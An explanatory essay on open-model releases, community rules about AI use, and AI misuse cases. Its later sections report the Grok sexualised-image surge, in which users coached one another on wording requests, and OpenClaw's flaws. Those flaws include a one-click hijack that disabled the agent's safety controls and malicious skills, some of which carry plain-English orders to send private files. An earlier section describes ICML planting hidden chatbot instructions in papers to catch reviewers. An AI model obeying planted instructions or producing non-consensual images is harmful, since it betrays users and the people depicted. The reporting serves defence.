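Few people seem to maintain a model after its release. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) uses data on 1.12 million Hugging Face models up to December 2024. Only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. Most models quickly became obsolete, and some groups of users moved from one model to the next. Moving to a newer model improves safety by leaving the old one's flaws behind, unless the newer model has the same flaws. A model that nobody discusses any more may also still be running inside a product.

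### How often products change their models

Researchers don't appear to have counted how many people with copies of an open model switch to a corrected version. The closest evidence is in *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026). They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects that use open models, and recorded changes in the models and software libraries each project relied on.

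| Measure | AI models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements of one by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a newer version | Not counted | 38.9% |

Developers mostly added models and kept the ones they had. They replaced a model in only 25 of the 2,814 pairs, less than 1%. They gave an update to a model or related software as the reason for only 11 of the 328 changes they explained.

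These figures probably understate uptake. A program that loads a model by name may fetch the developer's latest files under that name, and the study would record no change. The study also doesn't show how many of the models had a correction available, and a project has no need to replace a sound model. Still, libraries have routine updates that models seem to lack, and even with that routine, maintainers of ordinary software sometimes leave security fixes out of their official releases.

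### People who prefer a model that doesn't change

Some people choose open models because nobody can change them remotely. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely read the most discussed threads on 23 relevant topics. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another, so its size is unclear. One researcher did all the coding and discussed it regularly with the others. The threads show people's reasons for their views, but because they are popular threads on an enthusiasts' forum, they can't show how common those views are among all users of open models.

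Members wanted privacy, control and low running costs. One used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on local machines. Another calculated that a large job had cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Members also complained that hosted models were unreliable, and one said unannounced updates had broken their work. Those who stayed with hosted models or went back to them did so because open ones were hard to install, generally less capable, weaker in many languages, or more expensive for very heavy use.

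A company that silently corrects a hosted model for everyone may therefore drive some users to open models, where its corrections can't reach them. Some corrections would also be unwelcome. Members described the safety filters on commercial models as paternalistic, and "uncensored" versions of open models were popular. If a developer published new weights that refused more requests, many of these users would think the old version was better. They would presumably adopt an improvement in speed or accuracy much more quickly.

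The forum's members do fix things. They often share unfinished work, such as an unused dataset or an untested quantised model, and others point out what is missing and help to supply it. When the creator of a model called WizardVicunaLM couldn't afford to train larger versions, other members donated the computing power and published the results. When updates to the software for running models kept breaking older files, members backed a more stable file format, GGUF, and one of them started a steadier version of the software.

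This is evidence that an open community can find faults, share fixes and get people to use them. But the faults in these examples mostly stopped a model from working well for the person running it. That person notices a crash at once and has more reason to fix it than to fix a bias that harms somebody else. Lee and colleagues weren't looking specifically for security repairs, so forum users may have made some that their paper doesn't mention.

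### The move to safer model files

The best-documented fix to spread among open models concerned the files that store them. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in way to save data called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs when somebody opens it. Attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face that steal passwords or give the attacker control of the computer as soon as somebody loads them.

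Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, but no code to run. The security company Trail of Bits audited the software in 2023 for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI.

Hugging Face also built a tool that converts a model's files and offers the result to the model's owner, who can accept it with a click. Anyone could request a conversion, even of somebody else's model. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, followed these offers until August 2024. By then, owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open, though the acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

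Some of the owners who hesitated had good reasons. In the few discussions that followed offers to convert a model, people wanted to check that the converted model behaved the same way, and some reported files that crashed or gave worse results. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service. One developer said the point of safetensors was faster loading more than protection. That speed may have helped the format spread among people who weren't worried about attacks.

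Casey and colleagues also looked at 1,032 collections of model files that predated safetensors and had been modified in 2024. Their figures imply that about 400 of these (39%) had added the new format. The rate among all old models is probably much lower, because accepting a conversion in 2024 counted as a modification and so would have brought a neglected model into the sample. Of the owners who converted, 98.7% also kept the old files.

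*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, two and a half years after the release of safetensors, 44.9% of them still included a pickle file and 21% offered no other format. People downloaded the pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month.

Counting honest developers who have switched makes the fix look more effective than it is, because an attacker can still upload a pickle file. Users are safe only if their own software refuses dangerous files, but refusing every pickle file would also block the many good models that come in no other form. As a compromise, PyTorch, a widely used AI library, now loads a pickle file by default only if the file's instructions are on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the popular pickle-only collections they sampled had at least one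 model that this rule would block, and some libraries switch the rule off so that their models will load. The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, works out which instructions a library's models need. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test but also blocked about a fifth of the harmless ones, which might tempt people to switch it off too.

Safetensors has still protected many people. It also had advantages that most repairs to a model's behaviour would lack. One company ran the main platform and could automate the work, the new files loaded faster, and the conversion was meant to leave the model's weights unchanged. A correction to what a model says has to change the weights, so every owner would have even more to check. Owners would probably adopt it more slowly.

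### Research benefits and irreversible release

If fixes spread this poorly, the safety case for open weights must depend more on what outsiders learn from them. Tse and colleagues write that open weights let researchers check a developer's claims independently and test the attacks a real adversary would use, including retraining the model. They add that some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Outsiders usually can't reproduce the training, though, because developers seldom publish the data.

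These benefits are substantial, and Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that they may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. They also mention scholars who argue that flaws in open models are patched sooner, but add that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. The Hugging Face studies show little sign of that coordination. Research on an open model is more likely to improve the developer's next model than the copies already in use. Publishing the research can also help attackers exploit copies that nobody updates, just as publishing a software patch can.

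The International AI Safety Report also stresses that nobody can recall weights after their release. When the risks are unclear, waiting keeps both choices available, because a developer can still open a closed model later. But during the wait, researchers lose time and defenders go without a model they could run and adapt themselves. Permanence also has some benefits, since scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later and a company can't withdraw a model that a clinic has come to depend on.

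Releasing a model in stages can keep some of the benefits of open release while flaws are still easy to fix. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.AI co-wrote their framework, and they don't say how many flaws the early stages uncovered. Testing through a hosted service can't reveal flaws that appear only when somebody retrains the model. To find those before release, a developer would have to let outside researchers alter the weights under controlled conditions.

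## Whether users and communities form norms

A developer's filters don't apply to someone who runs an uncensored model at home. Apart from the law, the main restraint on that person is what other people will tolerate. OpenAI's argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt relies partly on this kind of restraint. A written rule may help, but it becomes a norm only when people expect one another to follow it.

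### Conventions in the laboratory

Experiments have shown that people can settle on a shared practice with nobody in charge. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online and put them in groups of 24, 48 or 96. In each round, pairs of players saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, didn't know how large the group was, and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

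Whether a group agreed on one name depended on who could meet whom. When each player had only four possible partners, neighbours soon agreed, but agreement spread no further. On average, about a third of the players ended up using the most popular name. When anyone could meet anyone, players did worse at first because no neighbourhood could settle on a name of its own, but in the groups of 24 everybody was using the same name by round 22. The single group of 96 also agreed in about the same time.

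In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the same game to find out how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who kept using a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players had switched by the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% switched, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

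Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure, and ten small groups couldn't establish one. Their model suggests that it would take a slightly larger minority to sway people attached to the old convention. The experiments also left out conflicts of interest, since nobody cared which name the group adopted, and a player who ignored the convention lost money immediately.

Rules about AI seldom work like that. Suppose, with invented figures, that admitting to AI use costs a programmer $20 worth of time because reviewers ask more questions, while hiding it costs nothing unless somebody notices. If reviewers notice one time in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than $200 before disclosing is cheaper than hiding (0.1 × $200 = $20). The number of other programmers who disclose doesn't change this calculation, so disclosure won't spread by itself the way a name did. Some people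 will disclose out of conscience. For the rest, the penalty could be a colleague's contempt as easily as a ban, but either requires somebody to be able to tell who is breaking the rule.

### Rules about AI-written text

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers six days after the chatbot's release, saying their quality was low. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) checked this complaint in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* and found that human answers scored about 10% better overall.

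Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 communities on different subjects. By April 2023, 18 of them had banned AI-written answers. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, ran a detector on about 230,000 answers from the months around the bans. Before the bans, the share of answers that looked AI-written was about the same in communities that later adopted one as in those that didn't. Afterwards, the share fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

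This is some of the best evidence that a community's rule about AI changed what people did. It is weaker evidence of a norm, because moderators were deleting answers and suspending accounts, so part of the fall reflects their enforcement. Contributors who disguised AI text would also appear to have complied. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), which presents a newer detector, still describes AI answers on Stack Overflow as hard to recognise. Moderators there removed some suspected AI answers only after the detector flagged them.

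The bans also had side effects. Ma and colleagues estimate that people asked 13% more questions after a ban, perhaps because they valued answers from humans. But the share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 17%, a drop of roughly a fifth. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology. Earlier research on mostly programming communities found that questions and answers both declined after a ban, so it is unclear whether such rules attract people or drive them away.

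Wikipedia has no single rule on AI text shared by all its language editions. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that their policies have developed unevenly. The English edition allows AI text under narrow conditions, has an organised clean-up project, and lets administrators quickly delete AI-written pages that no human has reviewed. Editors of the German edition have considered banning AI text altogether. The share of new articles that appear to contain AI text has been growing.

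When the rules on AI were unclear, the Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) fell back on older ones. They judged AI text by whether it was neutral, verifiable and free of original research, which Wikipedia forbids. Experienced editors could do this because they already shared those standards. Newcomers struggled because AI let them write a plausible article before they had learned what other editors would object to. An established community can therefore extend its norms to a new technology fairly quickly, but the technology also brings in people who don't know those norms.

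A disclosure rule can also leave much AI use undeclared. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reported that Wikipedia required editors to credit an AI only if the whole process was automatic. Under that rule, an AI could write almost all of an article and go uncredited because a human had glanced over it.

Reddit allows a broader comparison because each of its communities, called subreddits, can make its own rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, compared the rules of nearly 228,000 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule about AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had one. Rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities, and moderators' usual reasons were quality and authenticity. A community without a rule might still have a norm, or might never have seen any AI content.

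For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restricted AI content about enforcing the rules. The moderators looked for telltale signs in a post's wording and its author's behaviour, which was slow and often unreliable. Some used automatic detectors but didn't trust them to decide alone. The moderators were also wary of false accusations. They thought that explaining the rules to members had limited the disruption. But they couldn't know how much AI content they had missed, and 15 volunteers from the summer of 2023 may not be typical of moderators now.

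Some communities have adopted opposite rules. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found art subreddits that ban AI images, others that allow each member one a week, and one, r/aianimeart, that accepts only AI images. In r/aiArt, members may not question whether an image is AI-made. This resembles Centola and Baronchelli's groups in which each person had few partners, where neighbours agreed with each other but the group as a whole did not reach agreement. People who dislike a subreddit's rule can join another, so communities face little pressure to adopt the same rules.

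### Rules for AI-written code and bug reports

Open-source projects have written most of their rules about AI very recently. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found an AI policy in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. They also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of which dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half of the 92.

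| What the 281 policies provide | Share |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
| Require a person to review, understand or test the work | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Make the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI in discussions and comments | 27.8% |
| Permit or encourage AI in discussions and comments | 14.6% |

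Many maintainers accept code written by AI but want to discuss it with a person. The developers of the DuckDB database may hide comments they believe an AI wrote. Maintainers also commonly expect contributors to be able to explain what they submit. These may be the beginnings of shared norms, since separate projects have arrived at similar rules without being required to, although projects also copy one another's documents.

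Open-source projects haven't agreed on how to disclose AI use. The maintainers of the data-streaming system Kafka ask contributors to add a line to the record of a change, and suggest naming the AI as a co-author. RustPython's maintainers want a different line and forbid the co-author one. The maintainers of the Python library Requests tell contributors to remove AI co-author labels and take full responsibility. Someone who follows one project's rule could accidentally break another's. As in the naming game, contributors would benefit if every project picked the same label, but some maintainers object to particular labels, for instance because the label advertises an AI company's product.

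A few projects have ways to penalize people who break the rules. The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands, keep a public list of people who submit poor AI-written work, and other projects can consult it. The list comes closer to a norm than most policies do, because people in one community can object to what somebody did in another. Being put on it is also a harsh penalty for a beginner's mistake. The most common sanctions in the policies are closing the submission without much review and banning the contributor.

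Hora and colleagues counted what maintainers had written, so their figures don't show how often anyone carries out these threats or how many contributors obey. Their paper cites an older study in which most projects departed from their own written process for accepting contributions. There is little reason to assume that rules on AI are followed more closely.

Only 31.3% of policies cover reports of bugs and security holes. Maintainers who had more reports than they could check have begun asking for better evidence. In May 2026 GitHub, which pays for reports of flaws in its own products, began to require a working demonstration that an attacker could use the flaw to do real damage. According to Help Net Security, it also told people who use AI to check their findings before submitting them. Reporting a problem that GitHub has already said it won't accept may lower the sender's reputation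 score on HackerOne.

GitHub can enforce this rule much more easily than a rule about disclosing AI use, because its staff can run a demonstration and see whether it works without guessing whether an AI wrote it. Some open-source maintainers are moving toward similar rules. One described a change to their project's AI policy as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". But a person may notice a real flaw without being able to build an attack on it, and GitHub might then never hear about it. AI tools will also get better at producing demonstrations. GitHub has published no figures on whether reports have improved, and even if they have, people may be complying only to get paid.

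### Who admits to using AI

Records of code changes roughly show how many people follow disclosure rules. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, looked at eight mainstream scientific Python projects and 11 quantum computing projects. All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to say whether they used AI. In the median project, contributors did so in 4.56% of the changes they proposed from January to September 2026. Only three of the quantum projects ask, and the median there was 0.43%.

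Nobody knows how many of the changes involved AI, so these figures can't give a compliance rate. They do look low compared with a separate survey of people who use or write quantum software, in which 715 of the 917 who answered the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. But some of them may have used it only to read papers, and they didn't necessarily contribute to those 11 projects.

High disclosure can also give a false impression of a norm. In one project, half of the changes recorded in 2026 mentioned AI, but one maintainer accounted for 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosures. In other cases, the coding tool adds the disclosure label automatically.

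Contributors and maintainers may have bigger concerns than disclosure of AI use. Li and colleagues run an annual event at which newcomers help with quantum software, and they grouped the written comments of nine maintainers and 16 contributors by topic. Maintainers wrote more about human oversight and the burden of reviewing, and contributors wrote more about whether people understood their own changes. Only one person in each group mentioned disclosure. In 2026, five of ten maintainers said the event had given them more work than they expected, compared with none of eight in 2023. Some had spent time finding out how a contributor had used AI, even when the contribution was acceptable. These samples are very small, but the results fit the written policies, which require human involvement more often than disclosure.

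ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, caught some reviewers breaking an agreement not to use AI. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, for any chatbot given the paper to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found them in 795 reviews by 506 people who had made the agreement, and rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken it.

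Those 795 reviews were 1% of the total, but that figure understates how often reviewers broke their promise. The total includes reviews by people who hadn't made the promise, and the trap caught only those who pasted in the whole paper and left the phrases in the answer. The case also shows that some people will break a rule they have personally accepted, even in a profession where exposure is embarrassing. A milder rule that let reviewers use AI only to polish their prose would be harder to enforce, because detectors can't reliably tell polished text from generated text.

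Students and office workers also seem to conceal much of their AI use. Chahna Gonsalves reported in 2024 that as many as 74% of students at King's Business School in London didn't comply with a requirement to declare any use of AI in their coursework. They feared being penalised and found the rules unclear. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, over half of the employees who used AI said they had hidden it or presented its work as their own. People may under-report such behaviour even in a survey. But an employee who doesn't mention using AI to tidy up an email may not be breaking any rule.

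### GPT-2 and the norm that did not spread

In 2019, OpenAI tried to start a norm among developers of considering possible harm before publishing a model. It published GPT-2 in four steps, from a small version in February to the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Between steps, it looked for signs of misuse and discussed the risks with outside researchers.

Few other developers copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 at the time. In August two master's students published their own version of the full model. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger text generator all at once, though it consulted outside experts about the risks first. In October Google published a language model with 11 billion parameters. By the time OpenAI released the whole of GPT-2, holding it back no longer achieved much. The loudest objections were to OpenAI's caution, and few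 people criticised developers who published everything immediately.

Staged release survived in a different form. OpenAI let people use GPT-3 through a waiting list, and Z.AI went through several stages before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. But companies may also restrict access for commercial reasons or because they lack computing power. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week. Meta made the next one available to almost anyone. For staged release to become a norm, other developers would have had to hold back as well, and someone would have had to object when they didn't.

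In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI used its release of GPT-2 as an example of the cautious approach it had since given up in favour of iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, replied that publishing the model in steps and sharing lessons after each one was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also thought OpenAI's account put the burden of proof in the wrong place by treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

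The dates support Brundage on the first point, since OpenAI did release GPT-2 iteratively. Altman now traces iterative deployment back to GPT-2, which is also closer to Brundage's account than to the company's 2025 statement. The dispute matters because Brundage would have developers look for harm before taking the next step, while the other reading would let them release a model first and learn from what happens. Other developers can hardly be expected to follow a norm if the company's own staff can't agree on what it was.

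### Sora 2 and the owners of famous characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Living people had to give permission before others could use their likeness, but copyrighted characters could appear unless the owner objected. Users quickly filled the app with videos of cartoon characters and dead celebrities.

On October 3 Altman announced that OpenAI would give the owners of characters more control, closer to the rule that already required living people's permission. Three days later the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, demanded immediate action. In mid-October OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. Videos had also used the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness without his consent. On October 20 OpenAI issued a joint statement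 with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and promised stronger protection.

Altman said that the company was responding to users as well as rights holders. Users' videos did help expose the problem by showing what the original policy allowed. But each of these changes conceded something to an organised group with lawyers or a famous name, and many users complained that the new limits spoiled the app. If OpenAI had followed what most of its users were doing, it would probably have kept the characters. Studios also had copyright law behind them, while a private person whose face appeared in somebody's video had much less influence.

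OpenAI's changes were company policy, enforced by blocking requests. A norm would have meant users deciding for themselves not to make such videos. Some people appealed to users directly, including Zelda Williams, daughter of the late comedian Robin Williams, who asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Nobody seems to have measured whether such appeals changed what people made. Public release did bring the disagreement into the open within days, which is part of what its advocates hope for, but powerful organisations settled most of it.

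### The comparison with cars

Lehane compares AI with cars to support his view that broad access can enhance safety, and the comparison is reasonable to test. Cars were dangerous, the public got them early, and they are much safer now. In the United States, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 now.

More than three-quarters of the fall in deaths per mile since 1921 came before new cars had to meet any national safety standards. This is the best evidence for Lehane's side. Drivers and pedestrians presumably learned from experience, but over the same decades engineers improved brakes and roads, cities put up traffic lights, states began to require licences, and doctors got better at treating injuries. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from drivers' own habits.

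| Change in the United States | What brought it about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right | Custom among wagon drivers, then state laws | Nearly universal, since anyone who ignores it is in danger at once |
| Seat belts in new cars | A federal standard, from 1968 | In 1983 only about 14% of people wore them |
| Wearing seat belts | State laws, starting with New York's in 1984 | About 90% wear them now |
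| Cars that protect people in a crash | Lawsuits, notably one against General Motors in 1968, and federal standards | Makers could be liable for injuries that a better design would have prevented |
| Less drunk driving | Campaigns by victims' families from 1980, with stricter laws | Drunk drivers were involved in about 48% of road deaths in 1982, and about 30% in recent years |

Driving on the right is a convention like the names in the experiments. It needs little enforcement because everyone benefits from doing what others do. But most people had seat belts for over a decade and didn't use them. In 1974 the government required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, and drivers were so annoyed that Congress abolished the requirement the same year. Experience had taught the public to resent a device that would have saved many of their lives. Wearing a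 belt became normal only after states made it compulsory, though many people would probably now do it without the law.

The norm against drunk driving is a better example of one that people built themselves. Bereaved parents persuaded many Americans to see drunk driving as shameful, and friends began to take away one another's keys. But the campaigners also demanded tougher laws from the start, so their success doesn't show what disapproval alone could have done.

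Many people also died while these lessons were being learned. The United States had counted its millionth road death by the early 1950s, more than a decade before Congress passed its main car safety law in 1966. About 51,000 more people died in 1966 alone. Some of those deaths were unavoidable with the technology of the time, but others came from known dangers, such as steering columns that speared drivers in a crash. Carmakers could sell such cars for decades because no national standard prohibited them.

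Car crashes were easier for the public to learn from than AI harms are, because a crash is hard to miss, the police usually record it, and the driver is often among the injured. Someone who takes bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the harm with the advice, and a person who uses AI to cheat others doesn't suffer the damage. If drivers learned slowly from experience even under these better conditions, AI users are unlikely to learn quickly.

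### Norms that do harm

A community can also agree on a harmful norm. The confederates who overturned conventions in the laboratory succeeded because there were enough of them and they refused to give in. The same method would have worked for any name, including an insulting one. On an AI forum, a determined minority could make it normal to disclose AI use or to mock people who do.

MrDeepFakes was for years the best-known website for sexual videos that put a real person's face on somebody else's body. Its members traded videos, took paid requests and taught one another how to make better ones, almost always without the consent of the women shown. They had a norm, because they could expect approval from other members for something that most outsiders would condemn. They also shared technical fixes, much as the hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA do. Public access to the tools had produced the kind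 of helpful, inventive community that advocates of openness describe, but its members used their skills to abuse people.

The site even had a written rule that members could use only the faces of established celebrities. Catherine Han and colleagues, who studied the site, found that hardly anyone enforced it. Private individuals still became targets, and the rule may have helped members feel that what they were doing was acceptable. Victims had no say in the rule and no way to punish those who broke it.

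The site closed in May 2025. Its operators said a company they depended on had withdrawn its service. By then people had copied many of the videos elsewhere, and the members still knew how to make more.

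## When misuse moves faster than scrutiny

At its peak in 2023, after years of work by its members, the website MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 pornographic deepfake videos of about 3,800 people. In early January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making several times as many sexualised pictures every day. A picture of someone in a bikini is less explicit than a pornographic video, but few of the people shown in either had agreed to it.

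### Grok's sexualised images

Grok has an account on X, the social media site that xAI owns. Users can ask it to alter somebody's photo, and it posts the result publicly. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes a new editing feature that worked with requests as simple as "put her in a bikini". Users began making such requests in large numbers in late December 2025.

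| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 31 | Musk shares a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| January 5 | A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself posts "Immediately delete this" |
| January 6 | X's head of product announces record engagement on the site, without mentioning the pictures |
| January 8 | X limits Grok's image-making to people who pay for certain features |
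| Mid-January | X says it will no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes |
| January 22 | The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, publish estimates of the number of pictures |

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. The reporters ran 525,000 of the later images through two AI models, one to detect images of women and the other to detect sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

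The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, in which Grok made about 4.6 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling up gives about three million sexualised images, and for children

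(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's total is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and children. The Center also counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear.

Neither estimate measures how many people objected to their pictures. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't examine the original photos or the requests, or try to establish consent. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin did examine requests, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts in the sample asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. The sample is small, but it suggests that consent was uncommon.

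Conditions for correcting this flaw were nearly ideal, because the pictures were public, the people in them complained, and xAI could change Grok for everyone at once. Yet X imposed its first limit eight days after the surge began. At the newspaper's average rate, Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so acting five days earlier might have prevented up to a million.

xAI didn't answer the reporters' questions, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons for the delay. One plausible reason is that the surge coincided with the busiest days in X's history. Google, by contrast, had quickly switched off all of Gemini's pictures of people when they embarrassed the company. X's first step left the feature running for paying customers.

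The later fix was also partial. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely refused to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual content privately. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with a direct link could open the image.

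Governments acted at about the same time as the company. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. This pressure may have done more than users' complaints to bring about the mid-January limits, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

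X also made outside scrutiny harder. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says the company blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-made sexual images on the site, a problem that went well beyond Grok. Users shared what they learned, as advocates of release expect, but some were coaching one another on how to word requests for sexualised pictures.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers. It can run commands, read files and use the owner's passwords for other services. In early 2026, the number of copies reachable from the public internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, according to a count by the internet-scanning firm Censys, cited by the security company Adversa AI.

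Securonix's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* cites the security firm Noma, which found OpenClaw running with privileged access, and without IT approval, at 53% of its business customers over a single weekend. Another firm reported unapproved users at 22% of its customers. Both firms sell protection against such risks, and their customers are not a random sample of businesses.

A standard installation of OpenClaw didn't ask for a password. Mav Levin, of the security company depthfirst, found that a malicious web page could take control of the software after a single click. The page could steal the digital token that identified the owner, switch off the safety controls and run commands on the computer. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the developers released a fix in late January, and the details became public on February 3. The university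 knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

Public scrutiny had worked well up to this point, because somebody found a serious flaw and the maintainers fixed it before most attackers heard of it. But each owner still had to install the new version. Securonix lists 15,200 exposed copies on which an attacker could have run code.

Attackers had more success with OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, which users share through a public collection named ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. In late January the security company Koi checked all 2,857 add-ons and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Admin By Request, another security company, says 335 of them came from one coordinated operation. According to ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026), they posed as popular productivity tools and installed a program that stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency.

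Because the store was open, Koi could inspect every add-on without asking permission. But that openness also let one group of thieves publish hundreds of add-ons before anyone checked them, and a reviewer had to look through more than eight add-ons, on average, to find each bad one.

The collection kept growing, and so did the number of malicious add-ons, though their share may have fallen slightly. By May it held over 10,700 add-ons. The security firm Bitdefender put the number of malicious ones at about 900, and another firm, Antiy, put it at 1,184. That would be 8% to 11% of the total, though the firms may have counted at different times or included add-ons that ClawHub had already removed.

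OpenClaw's maintainers did fix many problems. According to longform.social, they arranged with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software, to check every add-on daily and block the dangerous ones. Releases in March and April required a login for browser access and stopped storing passwords as plain text. In *OpenClaw Security Guide*, Dragos counts 300 security advisories published by July, in four waves of repairs.

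Some of this work was avoidable, since requiring a password is a long-established precaution. Scanners that look for malicious code may also miss harmful add-ons for AI agents, because an add-on can do harm through ordinary English instructions, such as an order to send a private file to a stranger. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the people who lost money or data, so it is unclear how much harm occurred before the repairs.

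### How soon attackers use a flaw

OpenClaw's developers released their fix before its main flaw became public. Defenders across the software industry often don't get that chance. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a series of average times to exploit from Google's threat intelligence group. (The 22 seconds in the title is how long one criminal group takes to pass its access to another after a break-in.) Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses a different measure, the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

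| Measure | Earlier figures | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: average time from patch to first known attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to official listing | 8.5 days a year before | 5 days |
| Rapid7: average time from publication to official listing | 61 days a year before | 28.5 days |
| Rapid7: newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks | 71 in 2024 | 146 |

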